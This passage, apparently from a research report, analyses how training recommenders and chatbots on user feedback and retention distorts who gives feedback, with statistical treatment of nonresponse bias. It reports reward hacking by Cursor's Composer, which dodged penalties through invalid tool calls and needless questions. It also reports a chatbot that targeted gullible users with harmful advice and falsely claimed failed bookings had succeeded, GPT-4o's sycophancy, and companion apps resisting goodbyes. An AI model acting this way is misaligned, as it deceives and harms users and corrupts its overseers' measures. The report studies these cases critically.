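Developers can also leave users' departures out of the objective. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) describe a system that recommends podcasts on Spotify. They assume that a user has the same chance of leaving the service each day, whatever the system recommends.

To see what this removes, suppose a recommendation earns r today, the user is still there tomorrow with probability g, and their future is then worth V. The recommendation's total value is

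r + gV.

If recommendations can affect g, a system may give up some reward today to make the user more likely to stay. Suppose podcast A earns a reward of 1 today and podcast B earns 0.9, but B raises g from 0.98 to 0.99. If V is 40 in both cases, A is worth 1 + 0.98 × 40 = 40.2 and B is worth 0.9 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.5, so the system picks B. If the model instead fixes g at 0.98 for both, B is worth 40.1, and the system picks A.

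The assumption removes the arrow from the recommendation to the pool of subscribers in an influence diagram, so the system gets no reward for keeping subscribers or driving them off. The assumption isn't literally true, and Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a poor recommendation may annoy a user into closing the app. They make the assumption to limit how long users' journeys last in the theory, and leave out such indirect effects to keep the system simple.

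The system still has a strong incentive to bring people back, because its recommendations can affect V. It estimates how many days a user will listen to a podcast in the future, and favours recommendations likely to start a lasting habit. In one trial, this raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days for affected users. That figure isn't comparable with Kuaishou's retention results, because it excludes all other listening.

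Departures may also affect recommendations through the past listening data that the system learns from. If a listener's record stops because she cancelled her account, it can look as though she lost interest in the podcast. Podcasts whose listeners tend to quit Spotify could then score lower, even though in the theory recommendations have no effect on quitting.

### Who stayed?

A small change in total retention can hide a large change in who stays. Suppose 800,000 of an app's million users normally return each week. If a new recommender loses 10,000 local readers and keeps 10,160 more football readers, retention rises by 0.02%, about as much as in the trial by Li, Gao and colleagues. The three short-video trials report retention for users as a whole. Cai and colleagues divided users into two groups by activity to train RLUR, but they didn't report each group's retention.

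Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service, ranks job seekers for recruiters, who send messages called scouts to the ones they like. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* that job seekers with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches made little difference for people who already had several. They therefore ran a trial that moved some people with fewer than three recent scouts up the rankings.

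The boost applied only to people who already had a reasonable predicted chance of a match. When developers aim to minimise the number of people who leave, helping someone serves that aim only if the person would leave without the help and stay with it.

The trial ran for four weeks in November and December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group and about 20,000 job seekers on each side of the comparison. The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.128). The odds were 4.4% lower for people with no recent scouts, 5.2% lower for those with one or two, and 1.5% higher for those with three or more. This is the pattern one would expect if the method worked as intended, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

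The design adds to the uncertainty. Ute and colleagues randomly assigned recruiters, not job seekers, to groups, so many job seekers appeared in both groups. They also analysed only job seekers who had been shown to a recruiter in the trial. The new ranking affects who is shown, and probably brought more people at risk of leaving into its group. The researchers adjusted for 14 earlier characteristics, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

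### Satisfaction or habit?

Researchers often treat return visits as evidence of satisfaction. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, and *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a news trial whose researchers interpreted a 14% rise in visits the same way. Others build the assumption into how they measure satisfaction. Li, Gao and colleagues measure "user satisfaction" by session length, watch time and click rate, and *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) lists retention itself as a satisfaction metric. Researchers who use such measures could not find that an app had kept people without satisfying them.

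*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives as other reasons people return. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as two decision-makers, one reflective and one impulsive. The reflective one eventually gets all it wants from a session, but the user continues whenever the impulsive one is in control. If the impulsive one controls half of the decisions about whether to continue, the user watches one unwanted item on average before leaving. If it controls 90%, the average is nine, which raises engagement without giving the user anything more of value.

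Usage data can't easily separate these explanations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users return sooner after longer sessions, but heavy users may simply do both. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about their finding that Pinterest users who quickly revisited saved images were more active over the following month. They then trained the ranking to favour images that people would save and revisit. In a two-month trial with 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%, though the result doesn't show why people came back.

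A rise in heavy use can be seen as a success or a warning sign. In *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a Google recommender to rely less on users' most recent activity. The number of people using a service for short items for more than two hours a day rose by 2.95%, which the researchers count as a benefit. They also report a 0.56% rise in "overall enjoyment", but don't explain how they measured it.

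Surveys are a more direct test. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a research newsletter whose developers survey readers weekly, partly to learn how satisfied people are when they rarely click. The developers are still working out whether they need to pay readers to respond.

One large trial measured both retention and stated satisfaction. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, trained a short-video recommender partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" They tested it for seven days in two settings, with 5.1% of traffic. Their seven-day retention measure rose about 0.04% in both. Satisfied answers rose 0.93% in the first setting and 0.53% in the second, while dissatisfied answers fell 0.65% and 1.13%, respectively.

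These results suggest that retention and satisfaction can rise together, but the survey covers very little of what people watched. The app showed the question on about 0.5% of views, and users responded less than 2% of the time, so it collected fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. The question appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swiped away sooner were not asked. The response rate also rose by 1.6% to 1.7%, more than the share of satisfied answers did, so a change in who answered could explain some of the improvement.

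Li, He and colleagues also tested the relationship in only one direction. They trained on satisfaction and found that retention rose slightly. Researchers would have to survey the users of a system like RLUR or AURO to learn whether training on retention makes people more satisfied, and neither trial included such a survey. The closest evidence is that users gave fewer negative reactions to videos under AURO than under RLUR, but people who had stopped using the app could no longer give any.

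## What do assistants trained on live user feedback do?

The best-documented side effect of training coding assistants and chatbots on live user reactions is selective elicitation, a change in which moments get scored rather than in who scores them. The clearest cases involve coding tools. In other cases, including the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the system won approval by flattering users. Only one trial, by the chatbot company Chai Research, measured a large change in how many users remained to give feedback.

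### When showing nothing is the right answer

The coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers can accept or reject only the suggestions they see, so Tab affects how much feedback it gets by showing or withholding suggestions.

Over many requests, Tab's simplified reward (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing) adds up to

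accepted suggestions − 0.25 × suggestions shown.

The model loses a quarter of a point for each suggestion it shows and gains a full point if the programmer accepts it, so it scores higher on average by holding back any suggestion with less than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Jackson and colleagues' new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than their previous one, and its accept rate is 28% higher. They intended it to make fewer suggestions. They explain that even a perfect model sometimes has too little information to know what a programmer will do next, and that wrong guesses disrupt people's work.

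These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new model would show 790 for the same requests and programmers would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487, so the benefit to programmers is mostly fewer interruptions.

A higher accept rate alone doesn't mean that a model has improved. The rate is an average, so it rises whenever the model withholds a suggestion that is less likely than average to be accepted. A model that showed one near-certain suggestion a day would have an almost perfect accept rate but give users very little help. Tab's simplified reward is instead a sum, and withholding a suggestion with more than a 25% chance of being accepted lowers the expected total.

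### What Copilot's logs show about acceptance

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out where such a threshold should be if the aim is to save programmers time. Under their assumptions, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it).

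If there is no wait and it takes 3 seconds to check a suggestion, 8 to edit it and 20 to write the code instead, the threshold is 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. The researchers couldn't estimate these times well from usage logs, so their method predicts only the chance that a suggestion will be accepted, and hides it if that chance is below a cutoff.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two weeks of past data from 535 Microsoft programmers who used GitHub Copilot. In the test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. At one setting, the method would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. The researchers calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen to 45.6%, but they expect this figure is too high.

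The other reported figures imply an accept rate of about 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, the method hides about 53, including 4.6 of the 22.5 that programmers accepted. That leaves 17.9 accepted suggestions among the 47 it still shows. The accept rate rises by more than two thirds, even though programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted. They might still save time overall, but only a trial with programmers could establish that.

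Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 21 programmers labeled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. A system could therefore raise its accept rate by showing suggestions at better moments, without writing better code.

Using acceptance to choose which suggestion to show can lower quality. If each line of a seven-line function has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole function has about a 70% chance. A system that maximises acceptance would therefore do better by offering one line at a time.

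Mozannar and colleagues took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had a model trained on Copilot data predict which fragment programmers would be most likely to accept. The best choice would usually have been the complete solution. But when the model was given the first few lines, it scored a fragment from the first fifth of the solution highest in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, the top-scoring fragment was only the first token, which might be just the word "return".

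The model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot had shown, so this preference may partly reflect Copilot's own tendencies. Tab's developers say that their full reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which could counteract the problem.

### Avoiding the tasks it might fail

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, also learned to avoid unfavourable feedback, but in ways its developers didn't want. For example, it made invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which worked while the developers discarded examples with such calls. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success then scores −0.6 on average, so making an invalid call is better. The same is true for any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

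Training encouraged the invalid calls even though a discarded example can't directly reinforce anything. One possible explanation is that penalties for failed attempts made honest attempts less likely, which made everything else the model might do on hard tasks more likely, including invalid calls. Counting invalid calls as failures removes their advantage, because an honest attempt with even a 20% chance of success is then better than a call with no chance.

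In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues found that it had begun to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question contains no code, so it couldn't be penalised for bad code. Programmers do want an agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what the developers call a quirk in the reward, there was no point at which asking more questions stopped helping Composer's score, whereas Tab has such a point at 25%. Without a change, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. The developers noticed this by monitoring how often it edited code, and they changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though they don't say exactly how.

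Both are cases of selective elicitation, because the same programmers were using Composer before and after. Neither required the model to plan far ahead, since users typically respond within an hour of an edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is only partly reassuring, because a programmer who receives a polite question may have no complaint. In this case, the developers spotted the problem in a statistic about the model's behaviour.

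In a live test, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These results are encouraging, but an agent that attempted only safe edits could also do well on both measures.

Counting invalid calls as failures works less well on long tasks. In a post about the later Composer 2.5, Cursor explains that one call to a nonexistent tool, among hundreds of valid calls, hardly affects the final reward. The developers therefore insert a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the mistake occurred. They check how the hint changes the model's choices, then train the model to make those choices without the hint.

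### A chatbot that says goodbye too soon

Meta ran into a similar problem when it trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to any reply, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a Llama chatbot. They randomly assigned users to a version trained with no weight on hearts, a moderate weight or a high one.

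The high weight raised hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, and the moderate weight raised them by 9.7%. The 9.7% increase is less certain than it looks because the researchers treated every message as independent, even though one person can send many.

The chatbots also became more likely to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the high one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the high-weight version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The chatbots had learned to create the kind of moment when people give hearts, since people often leave one as they finish a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one.

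But this explains only a small part of the increase. If a reply with "bye" gets hearts at twice the average rate of 0.1%, raising the share of such replies by about 2 percentage points accounts for roughly 2 of the extra 28 hearts per 100,000 messages. Other ways of closing a conversation may account for more. Most of the rest probably came from tone, since the replies became more cheerful and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is unclear whether the cheerfulness served people better. The chatbot's score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16% with the high weight and 4% with the moderate one.

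Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. Among new users, a 10-point increase in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But hearts may predict retention without causing it. The researchers suspect that premature goodbyes could reduce long-term engagement, and they report no retention results from the live test.

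### Singling out users who reward bad advice

A chatbot can also tailor its behaviour to the people who are easiest to win over. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, and users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and training then made the best-rated responses more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

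In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful responses, such as encouragement to use drugs. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rated such encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

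A little arithmetic shows why so small a minority can matter. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's score by g and lowers anyone else's by h. A model that can't tell users apart gains from giving the harmful reply only if

0.02g > 0.98h,

so g would have to be more than 49 times h. A model that can recognise gameable users gains whenever g is above zero, because it can give everyone else a different reply. The size of the minority then matters only because the model needs enough examples to learn from. Williams and colleagues found that the model didn't need to be told who was gullible. It could pick up on other differences in users' backgrounds.

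Such behaviour is hard to detect with tests that average over many kinds of user. When 2% of the users in training were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores, which could make a harmful model look safer.

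The researchers also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios but had an odd effect in one where the chatbot booked tickets with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, but with it, the chatbot tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Like Composer's questions, this avoided a task that would have brought bad feedback, but it did so by persuading users to change what they wanted.

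The experiment can't show the pool of users changing, because the researchers fixed the share of gameable users and nobody could leave. The conversations were also short. When Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour. The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real ones, but the result for a 2% minority means that the risk would remain even if most real users were much harder to exploit.

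### ChatGPT's flattering update

The best-known case involving real users is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

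Before release, OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it judged the live trial partly by thumbs ratings and users' choices between two responses. If people like flattery, a more flattering model scores better on those measures. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

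OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people tire of flattery. But training for long-term satisfaction can also strengthen the incentive to influence who keeps using the product, especially if developers measure satisfaction by return visits or by the ratings of remaining users.

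Return visits may already have influenced which version of ChatGPT OpenAI approved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. In the April trials, a version called HH internally did best because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it.

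If this is right, ratings shaped the model and return rates helped decide which version to release. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a similar selection step revealed incentives that each learner's own training had hidden. But OpenAI chose among far fewer versions, and neither account reports how much return rates rose or which users came back more. The public evidence therefore shows that the model pleased people in ways that could harm them, but not that the mix of users changed.

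*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was asking for "better use of user signals" in December 2025.

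### Did more people stay with Chai's chatbots?

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, friends and mentors. The company's paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), reports some of the largest published effects of user feedback on retention. Its chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by today's standards, wrote four possible replies to each message. A reward model trained on users' past behaviour then picked the one to send, while the chatbot's own parameters stayed fixed.

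The researchers compared an assistant without a reward model to versions with one of three reward models, testing each on a separate group of at least 10,000 new users. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows the changes after 30 days, relative to the version without a reward model.

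| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points. Irvine and colleagues also report conversations up to 70% longer, which they say translates into a rise in retention of more than 30%. But in this trial, the reward model with the highest retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the one that lengthened them most had the smallest effect on retention. Avoiding replies that annoyed people seems to have done more to bring them back than prolonging each chat.

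This is good evidence that the reward model changed the pool of potential evaluators. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, compared with about 130 with the best one. If the developers collected ratings from everyone active that day, at least 30 of those 130 raters (23%) would be there because of the reward model. The paper doesn't report what sort of people they were, or whether some users who would have stayed with the original chatbot left.

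Chai's gain is far larger than the fractions of a percent in the short-video trials, but Chai compared its reward models with having none, while those trials compared a new recommender with one that developers had already tuned heavily. Chai's result doesn't show a model learning to exploit retention. Each reward model predicted only how a user would respond in the current conversation, and the company then checked which one kept the most users. The researchers planned to retrain both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations, which would let the people who stayed influence later versions.

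### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

A chatbot scored on the length of its conversations could also score higher by making it harder for users to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for this behavior in six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

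Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of cases on average. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never tried to. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

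One experiment tested whether these tactics work. In it, 1,161 paid participants chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. After a polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics averaged between 0.9 and 1.6 messages.

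Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

If developers count messages or minutes as signs of engagement, manipulative farewells raise the score by getting more feedback from the same people, which is selective elicitation. They may later reduce the number of people who give feedback. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. The study did not measure whether people came back.

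The audit also can't show that training on feedback caused this behaviour. Companies may have instructed their chatbots to act this way, or a chatbot playing a clingy character may have stayed in role. Chai published a method in 2023 for choosing replies that keep conversations going, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that resisted goodbyes. Its system may have changed before the audit, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that rewarding longer conversations is enough to produce such farewells.

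## How far can the choice of respondents move an average?

Most people who use an AI system never rate it. Han and colleagues found that users of Meta AI put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The average of the reactions people give can be far from what it would be if everyone responded, and survey statisticians have an exact formula for the difference.

### The gap between respondents and everyone

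Take a population in which each person has a score s. Let R be 1 for people who respond and 0 for people who don't, let f be the share who respond, and let E mean the average over the whole population. The respondents' average is E[Rs] / f, because silent people add nothing to the top and don't count in the bottom. Subtracting the population's average gives

E[Rs] / f − E[s] = (E[Rs] − f × E[s]) / f = Cov(R, s) / f.

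The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when people with higher scores respond more often. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds no matter why some people don't respond.

The news app's five readers have scores of +2, +1, +1, 0 and −2, so the true average is 0.4. If only the three readers with positive scores respond, the average of the responses is 1.33. The average of R × s over all five readers is 4/5, or 0.8, so the covariance of R and s is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. Dividing this by the response rate of 0.6 gives 0.93, which is the gap between 1.33 and 0.4.

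An app can therefore raise its measured average by raising people's scores or by strengthening the link between being pleased and leaving a rating. The second can take much less work when few people respond. Suppose the app has 10,000 readers, half of whom are pleased, and that 6% of pleased readers and 4% of displeased readers leave a rating. Its measured approval is then 60%. The table gives three ways to raise this to about 69%.

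| Change | Ratings from pleased readers | Ratings from displeased readers | Measured approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 1,000 displeased readers become pleased | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| 150 more pleased readers leave a rating | 450 | 200 | 69% |
| 67 displeased readers stop leaving ratings | 300 | 133 | 69% |

Suppose an AI system has 4,000 readers, half of them pleased, and 5% of each group give a rating. Measured approval is then 50%. The system could raise it to about 75% by winning over 1,000 displeased readers, or by stopping 67 of the 100 displeased respondents from giving a rating. If all 200 ratings came from pleased readers, approval would reach 100% without anyone becoming happier. If 80% of readers responded, approval couldn't exceed 62.5% without more readers being pleased, because at least 1,200 of the 3,200 ratings would come from displeased readers.

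### Why millions of responses can be worth a few hundred

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng splits the same gap into three factors. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes it,

respondents' average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between responding and the score, and Meng treats this correlation as a measure of data quality. The middle factor depends on the share of the population that responds. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the scores. If everyone had the same score, the choice of respondents wouldn't change the average.

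Even a very small correlation can bias an average substantially when f is small. If users rate one message in a thousand, the middle factor is about 32. Suppose half of all messages please the user, and users are twice as likely to rate those messages as the others. The correlation is then only about 0.01, but two thirds of the ratings are favourable instead of half.

Meng used the formula to examine why so many people were overconfident about the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed, very roughly, that all the late polls together had reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose voters are evenly split, and 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else respond. Trump's share in the polls is then 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so by that measure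 the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. But the usual formula for the margin of error would give less than a tenth of a point for a sample of 2.3 million.

Meng took the size of this response gap from a large online election survey, in which he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Trump. The calculation assumes that other polls had a similar gap, and it uses raw responses, which pollsters usually adjust. It shows how much a tiny gap can reduce a poll's accuracy, but it doesn't measure how wrong the published polls were.

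Collecting more responses reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when one side is more willing to answer. If ten times as many people responded, with rates of 9.5% among Trump's voters and 10.5% among other voters, the polls would still put Trump on 47.5%, while the margin of error would shrink to about 0.02 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

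Having more responses does help once they cover most of the population. Meng compares a survey of a random 1% of the population, of whom 60% respond, with records that cover 80% of the population but aren't a random sample. The records give the more accurate average unless the correlation between being included and the score is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. If the records cover 50% of the population, that threshold falls to about 13 times.

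Researchers can't calculate the correlation from the responses alone, because everyone in the data responded. They need an outside benchmark, such as an election result.

### Surveys of vaccination

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted COVID-19 vaccine doses, which provided another benchmark for surveys. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures for adults who had received at least one dose.

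| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Even if the CDC's own count was off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was still at least 14 percentage points too high.

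Axios–Ipsos was more accurate mainly because of how it recruited people. Its panel recruited members by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those without them. When Bradley and colleagues dropped the 21 offline respondents from one wave, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a percentage point. Small size was not an advantage in itself, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the benchmark.

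A similar pattern appeared in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) compared a survey with a median of 25,000 responses and one with 2,700. The larger survey's estimates were too high by 37 points on average, and the smaller one's by 14.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Delphi–Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they built it to detect local outbreaks and trends. Their paper *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper, argues that the error matters less for that purpose. If a survey is always 10 points too high, the error cancels when someone compares two weeks or two states. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking. The ranking was much worse in late March, but a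 random sample would still have needed nearly 4,000 people to match its accuracy. They also note that some respondents may have misreported whether they were vaccinated. This is a fair objection to how the 17-point overestimate is interpreted, because Bradley and colleagues' method doesn't separate misreporting from uneven response.

Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Developers who compare this month's ratings with last month's likewise need the bias to stay the same, and a new version of a system can change it by changing who responds.

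### Silent buyers and invited reviewers

On eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other after a sale, and nearly all the ratings are good. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. The researchers estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

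The researchers based this estimate on missing feedback as well as posted feedback. They sorted sales into 25 patterns, according to what each side posted, if anything, and who posted first. They then used a model to find the mix of private experiences and reporting habits that best reproduced the frequency of each pattern. If only satisfied buyers left positive feedback, their figures imply that about 85% of satisfied buyers left a rating, compared with about 3% of dissatisfied ones. Reciprocity seems to be one reason, since mildly dissatisfied traders were more likely to stay silent if the other side had already praised them. The estimate depends on the model, though, because nobody asked the silent buyers what they thought.

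Inflated ratings can still be useful for comparing sellers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, agree that eBay buyers are less willing to rate a bad experience, but find that after 25 transactions the ratings identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. As with the ranking of states, this works when the bias is about the same for everyone being compared, so it fails if some sellers can arrange for only happy customers to leave ratings.

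In a practice known as review gating, some businesses first ask customers privately what they thought, then invite only the pleased ones to post a public review. Even if every review is honest, the average will still be misleading, because the business has created a covariance between customers' satisfaction and whether they post a review.

US law treats asking only happy customers for reviews, known as gating, less strictly than forging reviews. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, in force since October 2024, bans trading in fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, among other things. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. FTC staff guidance says the rule doesn't specifically ban asking only customers who seem happy, but that doing so could violate the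 older and more general FTC Act. According to *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews*, by the law firm Revision Legal, gating can count as unfair or deceptive when it makes the posted reviews much more positive than they would otherwise have been. That difference is close to Cov(R, s) / f, the amount by which the choice of respondents moves the average.

Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), describes what appears to be the first case in which the FTC alleged that selectively asking satisfied customers for reviews can break the Act. Near Media's *With $4.2M Fine, FTC Kills 'Review Gating'* reports that the agency had already told ten review-management companies that this was improper.

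A business can also ask everyone for a rating, but at a moment when they are likely to give a good one. The FTC alleged in a complaint that the review platform Sitejabber asked online shoppers to rate their experience at checkout, before their purchases had arrived, and used the answers to inflate its clients' averages. Another example of this selective elicitation is the chatbot that learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

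### When better service makes an average worse

An average can also get worse because a product has started to work for people who couldn't use it before. Chris Zacharias, a former YouTube developer, gives an example in *Page Weight Matters*. He cut YouTube's video page from as much as 1.2 megabytes to 98 kilobytes and offered the new version, called Feather, to a fraction of visitors. After a week, the average loading time had gone up.

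This happened because a disproportionate share of Feather's traffic came from places with slow connections, including parts of Southeast Asia, South America, Africa and Siberia. The old page would have taken more than twenty minutes to load there, so most people hadn't been able to use YouTube at all. The light page took over two minutes, which made YouTube usable, and word had spread.

Suppose 100 people each load the old page in 10 seconds. The new page takes them 2 seconds and attracts 10 newcomers who each wait 120 seconds. The average rises from 10 seconds to 12.7, although the page is faster for everybody. The old average left out the people with the worst connections, because they gave up before the page loaded.

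Zacharias doesn't say how many people joined, and because visitors had to opt in to Feather, people with slow connections may have been especially likely to choose it. Either way, the average wrongly suggested that Feather had made loading slower, and he says he was about to abandon the project when a colleague found the cause. An automatic system trained to reduce average loading time would have had no incentive to look for that cause.

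### What surveyors do about it

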